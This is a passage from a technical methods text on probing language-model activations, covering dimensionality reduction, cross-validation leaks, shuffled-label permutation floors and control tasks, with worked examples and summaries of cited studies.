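The simplest option is to fix the number of components, k, in advance. Another is to keep enough components to explain a given share of the variance, such as 95%. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) used this second rule in *Detection Without Correction* to predict whether a language model would answer a trivia question correctly. They tested seven models, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, on 500 questions each, using five folds. The 95% threshold kept 97 to 184 components, depending on the model and fold.

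A variance threshold therefore doesn't give every probe the same flexibility. By Cover's formula, a linear probe on 97 components can separate almost none of the possible labellings of 400 training questions, while a probe on 184 components can separate about 7% of them. Fixing the number of components, k, makes the probes equally flexible, but the retained components then explain a different share of the variance in each model or layer.

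The threshold doesn't depend on the labels, so the researcher can't accidentally tune it to them. But a component's variance doesn't indicate whether it helps predict the label. In the two-dimensional example, a 99% threshold would keep only the useless component.

With few examples, the share of variance explained by the components is also misleading. Suppose the activations were pure noise with equal variation in all 4,096 directions. The first 20 components of 160 training activations would explain roughly 17% of their variance, because PCA picks the directions in which this sample happens to vary most. In new activations, the same 20 directions would explain 20/4,096 of the variance, or 0.5%.

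The researcher can instead choose k by inner cross-validation, as described for the nested procedure. This uses the labels, so in the two-dimensional example it would choose both components. It also makes the shuffles take far more computation. The choice can be unstable because an accuracy based on 160 inner predictions has a counting error of about 4 percentage points, although comparing two values of k is somewhat more precise because both use the same statements.

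Picking the best k on the outer folds has the same problem as picking the best layer. Reporting the scores for every k avoids this problem and lets the reader see whether the result depends on k.

### What happened when researchers varied the reduction

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) probed the open-weight model Qwen3-1.7B just before it answered each of 784 factual questions. The labels included whether the answer would be correct and, for the 549 questions the model did not answer correctly, whether it would refuse or make something up. The pipeline resembles the one in the invented example, with scaling, PCA to 16 components, and a logistic probe with C = 1 in five stratified folds.

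Kazei then repeated the analysis with 4, 8, 16, 32, 48 and 64 components. For each label, the accuracy at the best layer varied by at most 5 percentage points. Several labels scored highest at a value other than 16, so Kazei had not simply picked the value with the best scores.

| Study | Predicted label | Reductions compared | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazei | Correct answers, refusals and others | 4 to 64 components | Best-layer accuracy within 5 points |
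| *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* | Rhetorical or sincere question | 64 components or none dropped | AUROC differs by less than 0.01 |
| Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues | Toxic or harmless sentence | 1 component, 5 or more, or no PCA | Worse with 1, similar for the rest |
| Roy and colleagues | Correct or incorrect answer | 85%, 90%, 95% or 99% of variance | AUROC changes by at most 1–2% |

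None of these studies found that the exact number of components mattered much within the range it tested. For common labels and reasonable values of k, reducing the activations probably preserves most of the score.

Kazei's probe for correct answers reached 82.4%, only 2.4 points more than the best classifier without access to the activations, so a change of 5 points could erase that lead or triple it. The probe that distinguished refusals from made-up answers led by 7.4 points, so the conclusion drawn from it is less sensitive to k. That label is also an easy case for PCA. At layer 18, the first two components alone gave an accuracy of 86.9%, compared with 89.4% for 16 components at the best layer and 73.2% for always predicting a made-up answer.

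Kazei used PCA because he expected a logistic probe on all 2,048 entries to overfit massively. The sweep doesn't test this, because it ends at 64 components. The toxicity study's results on unreduced activations suggest that overfitting may be less of a problem than Kazei feared, at least for a label that is easy to decode.

*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* compared 64 components with the full activations, but only for probes whose weights are the difference between the two class averages. Such a probe weights each direction in proportion to the difference along it, regardless of the noise there. A logistic probe can put much more weight on a direction where the difference is small but the noise is even smaller. In the two-dimensional example, a difference-of-averages probe would lose much less from truncation than a logistic one, because it makes poorer use of the second entry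 when the estimated averages also differ slightly along the first. The comparison therefore can't show what the study's logistic probes lost to truncation.

The paper also points out that the 64th component explains well under 1% of the variance and each later one even less. But there can be hundreds or thousands of later components, and together they may explain a considerable share.

Five components were enough for toxicity, which is not surprising. Half of the sentences were toxic, and toxic language differs from ordinary language in many ways, so the difference between the classes probably contributed much of the variation. Roy and colleagues worked with a much weaker signal, with the best AUROC for each model ranging from 0.58 to 0.73. Even their lowest threshold, 85% of the variance, may leave many components, so the small changes they found don't show that a handful would be enough.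 Changing C from 0.001 to 10 also made little difference, at most 0.8%.

The score can stay stable even if the reduced features lose the direction that affects the model's output. Kazei studied this using a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a long list of features, most of them zero. One feature corresponded to typical refusal openings, such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". When Kazei pushed the activations far enough along this feature's direction, a refusal opening became the most likely next word for all 30 wrong answers tested.

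The space spanned by the 16 principal components contained little of the feature's direction. The highest cosine similarity between that direction and any direction in the space was 0.37, where 1 would mean the space contained it completely. A random direction in 2,048 dimensions would typically reach 0.09. Half coverage required about 60 components, and the space spanned by all 549 activations reached a cosine similarity of only 0.79.

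Yet the missing part did not matter for prediction, since the probe on 16 components had an AUROC of 0.944 and combining it with the feature did not improve it. The refusals evidently differed from the made-up answers in several related ways, and the leading components contained enough of these differences to predict the label. A researcher can accept this loss when testing only whether the label is decodable, but not when interpreting the probe's weights as the model's own direction for refusing.

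### Random projections and sparse features

Unlike PCA, which chooses directions by their variance, a random projection (the multiplication by random numbers mentioned earlier) chooses them without using the data. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* compared probes on 64 randomly projected features with probes on the full activations. The labels described people in short stories, for example whether someone had acted intentionally or had a duty to prevent harm.

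The probes on full activations generally did better than those on 64 random features. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near 50%. The researchers stress that the random projection measures the effect of compression and does not provide a chance level.

In the simplified model with equal noise in every direction, projecting 4,096 entries onto 64 random directions keeps, on average, 1/64 of the squared distance between the class averages. If m was 4, it falls to 0.5, and the best possible accuracy falls from 99.997% to 69%. A probe on random features can therefore score well above chance when the label is strongly present. If a full probe scores 75% and a probe on the random projection scores 72%, the small gap suggests that the information is spread widely enough to survive compression, and it doesn't cast doubt on the label.

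The comparison is still useful for judging a reduction. If 20 principal components predict a label no better than 20 random features, choosing directions by variance has not helped predict that label, however much of the variance the components explain.

Sparse autoencoders are a more ambitious way to reduce activations, because researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. If so, a probe on a few relevant features should need less data and be easier to interpret. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether an athlete played basketball. They used last-token activations from one layer of Gemma-2-9B and up to 1,024 training examples per label.

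The autoencoders produced between about 16,000 and a million features. For each label, the researchers selected the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes in the training data, and trained an L1-penalized logistic probe on them. Probes on more features generally scored better, but the mean AUROC across the datasets was still lower than for ordinary logistic regression on the full activations.

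An average could hide a benefit for particular labels, so they also simulated a researcher who picks whichever of several methods has the best validation score. The existing methods included penalised logistic regression, PCA followed by logistic regression, and three nonlinear classifiers. When they added the sparse-feature probes, the selection procedure chose those probes for 14 of the 113 labels, and the average test score fell slightly. Results were similar with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. When they flipped some training labels, the sparse-feature probes still did no better than plain logistic regression.

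In tests of eight labels on data that differed from the training data, for instance in another language, the sparse-feature probes often did worse than logistic regression. For a probe that recognised the phrase "living room", a separate language model ranked eight selected features by how relevant their descriptions sounded. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUROC on the changed data by 0.024, and by 0.052 on a second dataset. Some of the selected features had evidently tracked accidental properties of the training examples.

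These results give little reason to expect a higher score from sparse features than from a well-tuned penalty on the full activations, though better autoencoders might change that. Sparse features also make the floor take more computation. Unlike PCA, selecting them uses the labels, so the researcher has to repeat the selection within every training fold after each shuffle.

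## Which mistakes does the floor reveal, and which does it miss?

Kantamneni and colleagues chose their sparse features using only the training data. If they had chosen them using all the data and then split it into training and test sets, their probes could have scored well even on pure noise. Shuffling the labels exposes such a mistake only if the mistake raises scores on shuffled labels as much as on real ones. That often depends on which steps the researcher repeats after each shuffle and which labels can be swapped.

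### Features chosen with the real labels

Suppose the 4,096 entries in the invented example are all noise, each with a standard deviation of 1. The researcher compares each entry's average over the 100 true statements with its average over the 100 false ones, keeps the 20 entries with the largest differences, and runs a five-fold probe on them. By chance alone, the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of 0.14, so the 20 largest of 4,096 will be about 0.4 or more. These chance differences are also present in the test folds, because the researcher used all 200 statements to find them. By a calculation like the one in the previous section, the probe would score about 80% in cross-validation but 50% on new statements.

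If the researcher keeps these 20 entries and shuffles the labels 200 times, the shuffled scores will average 50%, because the researcher picked the entries to match the real labels. The real score beats every shuffle, giving a p-value of 1/201 for an entirely false result. If the researcher instead picks 20 new entries after each shuffle, again using all 200 statements, each shuffle gets entries that happen to match its labels and also scores about 80%. The real score then looks ordinary, and a floor at 80% for two balanced classes is an obvious sign of a leak.

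Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, ran this second kind of shuffle on 62 colon tissue samples, 40 of them tumours, with measurements of 2,000 genes. They shuffled the labels 20 times. Each time, they used all the samples to choose genes, starting from the full set and discarding those with little weight in a linear classifier. The average leave-one-out error was close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with eight.

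Repeating the gene selection within each training set gave ten-fold cross-validation errors between 40% and 45%. That is about as bad as guessing, since a classifier that labels 40 of the 62 samples "tumour" at random is wrong 46% of the time.

Repeating the selection after each shuffle exposes the leak but doesn't fix the test. With 128 genes, the shuffled error is already close to zero, so the error on the real labels can hardly be lower, even though the two kinds of tissue do differ. With another selection method, Ambroise and McLachlan found three genes that gave a leave-one-out error of 6.5% on the real labels. Moving the selection inside the cross-validation raised the error to about 15%, which is still far better than guessing. The researcher therefore has to move the selection into the training folds and then recompute both the score and the floor.

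Statisticians often teach this mistake with simulated noise. *Example of a common cross-validation mistake* takes one version from the textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*. It has 50 samples in two equal classes and 5,000 random predictors, and the analyst keeps the 100 predictors most correlated with the labels. All 100 would typically have sample correlations stronger than about 0.33, although the true correlations are zero. In lecture slides on a similar case with 200 selected genes, Hastie (2005) notes that the cross-validated error can be zero when the true error is 50%, and that several high-profile papers had recently made the mistake.

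A smaller leak is harder to notice. The blog post *Cross-Validation Gone Wrong* picks only two random features using all the data and gets an average accuracy of 60.85% over five folds. The spread across folds implies a standard error of 1.1 points, so the result seems to be almost ten standard errors above chance. An accuracy of 61% is also believable for a probe, unlike an error of zero.

Dropping examples can have the same effect as choosing features. When Ambroise and McLachlan left out six colon samples with doubtful labels, the estimated selection bias almost disappeared. They note that this is expected, because the error must approach zero if an analyst deletes every sample that is hard to classify. In the invented example, the probe gets 84 of the 200 statements wrong. If the researcher drops 40 of these as "ambiguous" and the other predictions stay the same, the accuracy rises from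 0.58 to 0.725. Shuffling the remaining 160 labels would still give a floor of about 0.50. If the researcher also dropped 40 errors after every shuffle, a typical shuffled score would be 100 out of 160, or 0.625.

### PCA or scaling fitted on all the data

PCA and scaling don't use the labels. If the researcher fits them once on all 200 activations, including the test folds, the real run and every shuffled run use the same features. The earlier argument about flipping the labels of the test fold still applies, so the balanced shuffles average exactly 50% with or without this leak.

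The p-value also remains valid. If the labels are exchangeable given the activations, they are exchangeable given anything computed from the activations, so fitting PCA on all the data can't make unrelated labels look decodable. But when the labels are related to the activations, the score may be a poor estimate of how the probe would do on new statements.

Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, define the resulting bias as

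bias = E[e_val − e_gen].

Here e_val is the average error on the held-out examples, which helped determine the preprocessing, and e_gen is the expected error of the same preprocessing and predictor on new examples. Cross-validation overestimates the predictor's error when the bias is positive and underestimates it when the bias is negative.

Many researchers consider this kind of preprocessing harmless. Moscovich and Rosset quote *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, which allows an analyst to select the 1,000 predictors with the highest variance before cross-validation because the selection doesn't involve the class labels. They also reviewed 20 *Science* papers with cross-validated predictions, published over a year and a half. In seven of them, the researchers had preprocessed the whole dataset before cross-validation, in one case with PCA.

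Their main simulation used 100 or 1,000 features, all of which affected the response, and made four of them larger than the rest. They kept the eight features with the highest variance across the training and validation examples combined, then fitted a linear regression. The validation error, averaged over a million runs, was higher than the true error in every setting they show.

This bias makes the regression look worse on the validation data than on new data because of how the features were selected. A feature can get into the top eight because the validation example happens to have an extreme value on it. That extreme value then multiplies any error in the feature's estimated weight. New examples have more ordinary values, so the error affects their predictions less. The bias was large enough to reverse a decision in one setting with 100 features and 20 to 25 training examples, where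 the regression did worse than always predicting zero when tested on the validation data but better when tested on new data.

Their second example can have the opposite bias. Each example belongs to one of C equally common categories, and each category has its own average response. The analyst merges categories that appear only once in the whole dataset into a "rare" group and predicts zero for it. A held-out example counts towards the size of its own category, so it ends up in the rare group less often than a new example would. For leave-one-out with n training examples and no noise, the bias is

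−(n/C)(1 − 1/C)ⁿ.

With 20 categories and 20 training examples, the estimated squared error is 0.36, half the true value of 0.72, so the bias is −0.36. In simulations with a higher cut-off for "rare", the sign of the bias changed with the amount of noise and the size of the validation set.

Rescaling can also bias the result. Moscovich and Rosset proved that, for a simplified regression with an L1 penalty and no noise, scaling the features on all the data always makes the estimated error too high. In simulations of ordinary L1-penalised regression, the estimate was too high with 5 features but not always with 10,000.

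In all three examples, the bias disappears as the number of examples grows while everything else stays fixed. This offers little reassurance for probing, where a researcher may have 200 examples with 4,096 entries each. In a simplified version of the variance example that keeps a single feature, the bias approaches p/n as the number of features p grows and the training size n stays fixed. This result doesn't directly apply to a logistic probe, because it concerns squared error in a regression where every discarded feature still influences the response. The paper doesn't cover classification or PCA.

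They also constructed an absurd preprocessing step to show that the bias need not disappear with more data. The step leaves every example in the dataset unchanged and maps all other examples to one fixed point. A probe that scores 80% in cross-validation would still score 80% after this step, with its floor still at 50%, but it would give the same answer for every new statement.

Fitting PCA on all 200 activations has a similar but much milder effect. The leading components capture much more of the variation in the activations used to fit them than in new ones, as the pure-noise example in the previous section showed. Because the test activations are used in the fit, they look much more like the training data than new activations do.

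Hornung, Bernau and colleagues (2015), in *A measure of the impact of CV incompleteness on prediction error estimation*, measured the effect of PCA on 20 real biomedical datasets, which had between 30 and 121 samples. They ran cross-validation once with PCA fitted on all the data and once with PCA fitted anew in each training set, and computed

1 − (error with PCA on all the data) / (error with PCA in each training set).

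A value of 0.08 means the mistake made the error look 8% smaller. Each error is an average over 300 repetitions. The following results are for five folds and cover all 20 datasets.

| Principal components | Linear discriminant analysis | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.1% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 3.7% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 0% | 6.1% |
| 15 | 0% | 9.9% |

Linear discriminant analysis is the closer of the two to a logistic probe. If its largest value applied to the invented example, the error would fall from 0.42 to about 0.39, raising the accuracy from 0.58 to about 0.61. The effect varied widely, and for some datasets it was much stronger than these overall figures. Selecting variables with the labels distorted the error far more. On four of the datasets, using all the data to choose 20 variables made the five-fold error look 47% smaller, and choosing five made it look 59% smaller.

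Hornung and colleagues set negative values of their measure to zero, so some zeros in the table could be cases of pessimistic bias like the one in the variance simulation. Part of the difference may also have a harmless cause, since PCA on the whole dataset estimates the components from more samples. Hornung and colleagues still recommend repeating PCA in every training set.

For probes on language models, Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, measured the size of a related but weaker leak. He trained probes to tell whether a person or an AI had written a German text, and chose the penalty by an inner cross-validation. He fitted the scaling and a PCA rotation on the whole outer training fold, so the inner validation texts had helped determine both. The outer test texts had not. He then refitted both steps within every inner split and compared the results on 300 short chat messages,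 using the sensitivity measure

d′ = √2 · z(AUROC),

where z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The strict version lowered d′ by an average of 0.03, and the changes for individual models lay between −0.20 and +0.12. For a probe with an AUROC of 0.920, these changes would give 0.917 on average and between 0.897 and 0.932 at the extremes.

This leak could affect the outer score only through the choice of penalty. If the rotation kept all the components, it had no effect on an L2-penalised probe, as the previous section explained, so only the scaling could have mattered. The small average change therefore suggests that leaked scaling inside a tuning loop does little harm, but it is weak evidence about keeping 20 components fitted on all the data, test folds included. Fitting both steps within each training fold, in the order given for the five-fold procedure, removes the need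 to guess how much a leak matters.

### Paraphrases on both sides of a split

Suppose the 200 statements are 100 facts in two phrasings each, and the researcher assigns statements to folds without keeping the two phrasings of a fact together. For about 80% of the test statements, the other phrasing is in the training data. A probe that memorises facts can label those statements correctly and guess the rest, which gives an accuracy of about 0.90. It would be just as accurate if the researcher had labelled each fact by tossing a coin.

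Shuffling the 200 labels individually doesn't reveal this. After the shuffle, the two phrasings of a fact have the same label only about half the time, so remembering one label doesn't help predict the other. The floor stays at about 0.50, so the score of 0.90 seems like overwhelming evidence.

If the researcher shuffles labels by whole fact, the two phrasings of each fact always share a label, and the memorising probe scores about 0.90 on every shuffle. As with feature selection, the high floor is the warning, because shuffled scores well above 0.50 on two balanced classes mean that some information about the test labels is reaching the probe.

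The leak is smaller for a probe that can't memorise much. If the two phrasings produced identical activations, a least-squares probe on 20 noise features would score about 0.60. The smaller leak may be more dangerous, because 0.60 is a plausible score on an obscure subject, while 0.90 would look suspicious. Shuffling labels by statement would give the 0.60 a p-value near 0.005, but shuffling them by fact would show that meaningless labels typically produce such a score.

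Grouped folds remove the leak and make the floor's average correct, but shuffling labels one statement at a time still makes its spread too small. The spread is about 0.035 instead of the 0.050 calculated earlier for a probe that gets both phrasings right or both wrong. As a result, a test that should produce 5% false positives would produce about 12%.

Many datasets pair each true statement with a false one about the same subject. Splitting these pairs across folds can lower the score, because a probe that learns to identify subjects predicts the label of the partner it was trained on, which is always wrong. If it always did this, its accuracy would be about 0.10. It would be at chance on the 20% of test statements whose partners are in the same fold and wrong on the rest. Shuffling labels freely would again give a floor of 0.50, but swapping them only within pairs would give about 0.10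 and reveal the problem.

### A confounder tied to the label

A researcher can divide the folds correctly and fit every step within the training data, and still have a probe that predicts the label from something other than truth. Suppose 100 of the statements are short and 100 are long, and 70 of the short ones but only 30 of the long ones are true. A probe that detects only length has an accuracy of 0.70. Shuffling all 200 labels breaks the connection between length and truth, so the floor is at 0.50 and the probe scores well above it.

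The researcher can account for length by shuffling labels separately within the short statements and within the long ones. Every shuffle then has 70 true statements among the short ones and 30 among the long ones, so the probe that detects length scores 0.70 each time. A score of 0.70 on the real labels is no better than this floor. A score clearly above it means that the activations contain information about the label beyond whether a statement is short or long.

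This works only for confounders that the researcher has thought of and recorded. The researcher has to divide a continuous one, such as the number of tokens, into ranges. If the ranges are wide, true statements may still be shorter than false ones within each range, and the probe can use the difference. Narrow ranges leave fewer labels to shuffle in each.

Shuffling can't help when the label and the confounder coincide completely. If every short statement is true and every long one is false, shuffling within each length group always reproduces the real labels, so the p-value is 1. This is the correct result, because no analysis of those 200 statements could distinguish truth from length.

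*Cross-validation Exercises*, from a genomics course, includes a less extreme case. Students first predict which of two groups a sample belongs to, then use the same data to predict whether the sample's date was in June. The error is much lower for the date. According to the exercise, the predictors may contain no information about the groups, because the groups and dates overlap. One way to check would be to shuffle the group labels separately within the June samples and within the rest.

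### When to restrict the shuffles

The fixes for paraphrases and confounders both follow from the requirement that the labels be exchangeable. A researcher should therefore consider how the labels were assigned and shuffle them only in ways that process could have produced.

If several examples must have the same label, such as paraphrases of a fact or recordings from a patient with a single diagnosis, the researcher should move their labels together. Zare therefore gave all of a person's segments the same shuffled diagnosis. When groups differ in size, it is safest to exchange labels only between groups of equal size. Otherwise the number of "true" labels changes between shuffles, and a relation between group size and truth could affect the result.

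If each group contains both labels by design, the researcher should shuffle within the group. In the authorship study, each of Laubrock's groups consisted of a human text and the AI texts derived from it, so he kept the groups whole in cross-validation and shuffled labels only within them. One of his datasets had 119 textbook chapters, each with one human and one AI summary. Shuffling labels across the whole dataset would often give both summaries of a chapter the same label, which could never happen in the real data.

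In that case, free shuffling makes the floor too wide. Suppose a probe's output depends only on the chapter, so it gives both summaries the same answer. On the real labels it gets exactly one of the two right, and its accuracy is exactly 0.50. On freely shuffled labels it would sometimes get both right and sometimes neither, so its accuracy would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.03. The test would then miss weak effects. With paraphrases, free shuffling makes the floor too narrow and produces too many false positives.

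Labels can also be shuffled within topics, recording sessions or positions in a chain of thought. Some datasets need both restrictions. If a dataset contains paraphrases of facts on several topics, and some topics have more true statements than others, the shuffles should keep the same label on all paraphrases of a fact and move labels only between facts on the same topic. Successive passages of one text also tend to resemble each other and have the same label. Shuffling their labels one at a time breaks up the runs of identical labels, so the floor is likely to be too narrow.

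Restricting the shuffles reduces the number of possible labellings. This hardly matters for the 119 pairs of summaries, which still have about 7 × 10³⁵ possible labellings. But suppose the 200 statements come from eight sources, four with only true statements and four with only false ones. There are then just 70 ways to assign the labels to the sources. Exchanging "true" and "false" everywhere gives the same accuracy, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/70, or about 0.029. Free shuffling would allow much smaller p-values, but it would treat the 200 statements as independent when the data contain only eight independent units.

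The figures in the table below assume two balanced classes and come from the invented examples.

| Mistake | What the researcher shuffles | Does the floor move? |
|---|---|---|
| Features chosen on all the data with the real labels | Labels, after choosing the features once | No, it stays at 50% |
| Features chosen on all the data with the real labels | Labels, choosing the features again each time | Yes, to about 80% |
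| Hard examples dropped after a look at the errors | Labels of the remaining examples | No, it stays at 50% |
| PCA or scaling fitted on all the data | Labels, in any way that keeps the folds balanced | No, it stays at 50% |
| Paraphrases split across folds | Labels of single statements | No, it stays at about 50% |
| Paraphrases split across folds | Labels of whole facts | Yes, to as much as 90% |
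| True and false partners split across folds | Labels within each pair | Yes, to as little as 10% |
| Length related to truth | All labels | No, it stays at 50% |
| Length related to truth | Labels within each range of length | Yes, to about 70% |

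## How does a shuffled-label floor differ from a control task?

In the paraphrase example, the researcher shuffled the labels by whole fact and split the phrasings across folds, and a probe that memorised facts scored about 0.90 on meaningless labels. The high score revealed a mistake. Hewitt and Liang (2019) created the same situation on purpose in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, to measure how much a probe can memorise. Their probes predicted a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model that computes a vector for each word in a sentence.

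### One random label per word

A word type is a distinct word, such as "run", and a token is one occurrence of it. Hewitt and Liang built their control task from word types.

1. List every word type in the vocabulary.
2. For each type, draw one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, with common tags more likely, so that the tag frequencies resemble the real ones.
3. Give every token the tag of its type, whatever the sentence. If "run" draws "adjective", every "run" in the training and test sentences counts as an adjective.
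4. Train the same kind of probe on these tags, with the same settings, and score it on held-out sentences.
5. Subtract this score from the probe's accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

To label "run" correctly in a new sentence, the probe has to identify the word from its activation and have memorised the tag assigned to it in training. Grammatical information doesn't help. The probe can do no better than chance on words that weren't in the training data, so its accuracy can't be much higher than the share of test tokens whose word type appeared in training.

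Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated English text. They compared linear probes with small neural networks.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, rank-10 weights | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
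| Network with a much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The network scores only 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags. The gap is wider on the control tags because the network can memorise an arbitrary tag for most words. The linear probe also memorises a great deal, but the network's extra capacity may explain its small advantage on the real tags.

A probe with rank-10 weights compresses the activation to ten numbers, then computes the scores for all 45 tags from them. This resembles a probe on reduced features, except that training uses the labels to find the ten directions, while PCA ignores them. The restriction lowered the linear probe's accuracy by only 0.2 points on the real tags but by 7.2 on the control tags. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units had a larger effect, although the paper gives the new size as 10 in one place and 45 in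 another. Dropout, a popular way to restrain a network by randomly switching off units during training, did not make the network more selective.

The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, at 96.6%, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer is closer to the original word vectors, so a probe can more easily identify the word there and use it to predict the tag.

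Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, which is not the same as the accuracy that remains once memorisation is removed. In a second task, the probes had to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. In the control version, each word type always pointed to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A network with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. The negative value means only that the control task was easier for this probe.

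### Random labels for single examples

Suppose a researcher gives each token its own random tag instead. "Run" might then be an adjective in one sentence and a preposition in the next, so the training tags don't help predict the tag of a held-out token. The highest expected accuracy for any probe is the share of the most common tag. If that share is 13%, subtracting it from the real accuracies gives 84.2 points for the linear probe and 84.3 for the network. These differences measure accuracy above chance, not selectivity. They make the two probes look equal, although one can memorise far more words than the other.

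The same is true of the 200 statements in the invented example. Balanced shuffles average 0.50 for any probe, so a real score of 0.58 gives a "selectivity" of 0.08, no matter how many labellings the probe can fit by Cover's count.

| | Shuffled-label floor | Control task |
|---|---|---|
| What gets a random label | Each example | Each word type or other identity |
| Do the training labels help on held-out data? | No | Yes, if the identity recurs there |
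| Average accuracy with two balanced classes | 50% | From 50% to almost 100% |
| What the researcher learns | Whether labels and activations are related | How well the probe can memorise identities |

A control task can differ from a shuffled-label floor only if the same identities occur in both the training and test data. In the city statements described at the start, a researcher could give each country one random label, so that all statements ending in "China" would share it. With randomly assigned folds, the probe could learn the label for China in training and apply it in testing. If the researcher kept each country in a single fold, the control accuracy would average about 50%. It would also average about 50% with 200 statements about 200 unrelated subjects, because the probe would have no recurring subject to memorise.

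A single control task also gives no p-value. One random assignment is usually enough for a stable score when there are thousands of word types, because lucky and unlucky draws average out. With 30 countries, the score could change noticeably from one assignment to the next, so the researcher should average it over several assignments.

### Two procedures with one name

Hewitt and Liang distinguish their task from earlier work that randomised labels example by example to test whether networks can fit noise. Recent papers often don't make this distinction. For example, Barez and colleagues define a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, without requiring inputs of the same type to share a label. A researcher who applied this definition to 200 unrelated statements would compute one draw from a shuffled-label floor, subtract it from the probe's accuracy on the true labels,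 and call the result "selectivity".

Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) did almost exactly this in *Cosine Misleads*. They trained five versions of a model that answers questions about images. Before answering, the model generates a series of vectors and feeds them back to itself in place of words. They then trained logistic probes on 191 questions to predict the answer, a letter from A to D. The procedure was close to the one in the invented example, with five stratified folds, scaling within each fold and C = 1, but without PCA. For the control task, they gave each question a random letter, citing Hewitt and Liang. Each question occurs only once, so its random letter doesn't help a probe predict the letter for any other question.

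Zhang and colleagues report a selectivity above 25 points in all five versions for activations at the point where the model writes its answer, and conclude that the probe's capacity does not explain the result. The conclusion is sound, but the control adds little support for it, because memorising questions could not have raised the held-out score.

A more practical problem is that random letters don't preserve how often each answer occurs. Zhang and colleagues drew the four letters with equal probability, so chance was 25%. The real answers were A for 71 questions, B for 70, C for 27 and D for 23, so a probe could score 37.2% by always choosing A. Shuffling the real letters would have kept these counts and given a floor of about 31% for a probe that predicts each letter as often as it occurs, and up to 37% for one that predicts the common letters more often than that.

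At the answer position, the weakest version's accuracy of 48.7% is 23.7 points above 25%, but only 11.5 points above the 37.2% from always choosing A. Probes on the vectors that the model feeds back to itself scored between 32.5% and 41.9%, and four of the five scored below 37.2%. This strengthens the paper's conclusion that these vectors contain little information about the answer.

One draw of random letters is also noisy. Zhang and colleagues report selectivity below 10 points for the fed-back vectors in every version, including the one with 41.9% accuracy. Its control accuracy must therefore have been above 31.9%, which is more than two standard deviations above the 25% expected from 191 independent guesses. Scores from 200 shuffles would have shown how often such a result occurs.

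### A study that ran both

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used both procedures on the same probes. They had two language models answer questions from 25 sets of reasoning problems by writing out their reasoning, and recorded the activation at each token. They then asked the same question again, told the model to answer immediately, and replaced the last activation of this prompt with one from the written reasoning. They labelled the inserted activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't.

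A linear probe predicted this label from the activation. Mehrafarin and Konstas kept all the activations from a question in the same fold, so the probe could not rely on memorising questions. But it might still use an activation's position in the reasoning, because earlier positions recovered the answer more often than later ones. Grouping the folds by question doesn't prevent this, because the positions recur in every question.

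They addressed the problem in two ways. First, they gave every activation at a given position the same random label, drawn so that the overall share of recovering activations stayed the same. This is a control task in Hewitt and Liang's sense, with positions in place of word types. Second, they shuffled the real labels among the activations at each position, separately within each fold, which is a restricted shuffle like those in the previous section. They call both methods controls and the difference from either one "selectivity".

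| Average AUROC over the 25 sets | Real labels | One random label per position | Real labels shuffled within positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 29 | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 25 | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The score of 0.615 measures how well the probe can learn arbitrary labels for positions. A lookup table given the exact position of every activation would score close to 1. The 0.221 difference from the real score therefore compares the real task with an artificial one, and does not measure how much the real probe gained from position.

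Shuffling within positions suits that question better. Each position keeps its true success rate, so the score of 0.552 measures how much this kind of probe gains from the real relation between position and success. The difference of 0.284 comes from whatever else separates recovering activations from failed ones at the same position. For Qwen, the two differences were 0.197 and 0.263.

For Llama on multi-step arithmetic, the real AUROC was 0.879, and the two differences imply scores of 0.747 with random labels per position and 0.699 with shuffled labels. Position alone was a good predictor on these problems. The order reversed on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with 0.554 for random labels and 0.574 for shuffled ones. There, the probe could use the real pattern of success across positions more easily than an arbitrary one.

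Shuffling labels within positions also breaks the link between labels and questions. If some questions have many recovering activations and others have few, a probe that recognises the easier questions will beat this control even if it can't tell recovering from failed activations within one question. Repeating the shuffle 200 times wouldn't give a reliable p-value either, because each shuffle breaks up runs of similar labels on neighbouring activations.

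Both control probes used the penalty that Mehrafarin and Konstas had chosen for the real labels. This is reasonable for a control task, which measures what a particular probe can memorise, but a shuffled-label floor requires retuning the penalty after each shuffle.

The procedures also differ when a probe trained on one set of problems is tested on another. The random labels for position 12 in the two sets are unrelated, so the first control is useless. The second still works because success rates may depend on position in similar ways in both sets. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.518 for Llama and 0.507 for Qwen on other sets, compared with 0.663 and 0.630 for probes trained on the real labels.

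### Does control accuracy measure the probe alone?

Hewitt and Liang designed their control tasks so that only the probe could learn them. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this assumption in *Probing via Prompting*, using GPT-2 and a copy with random weights. They compared a logistic probe, a small network, and a method that trains a prefix of 200 vectors, placed before the input, to make the model itself output the tag.

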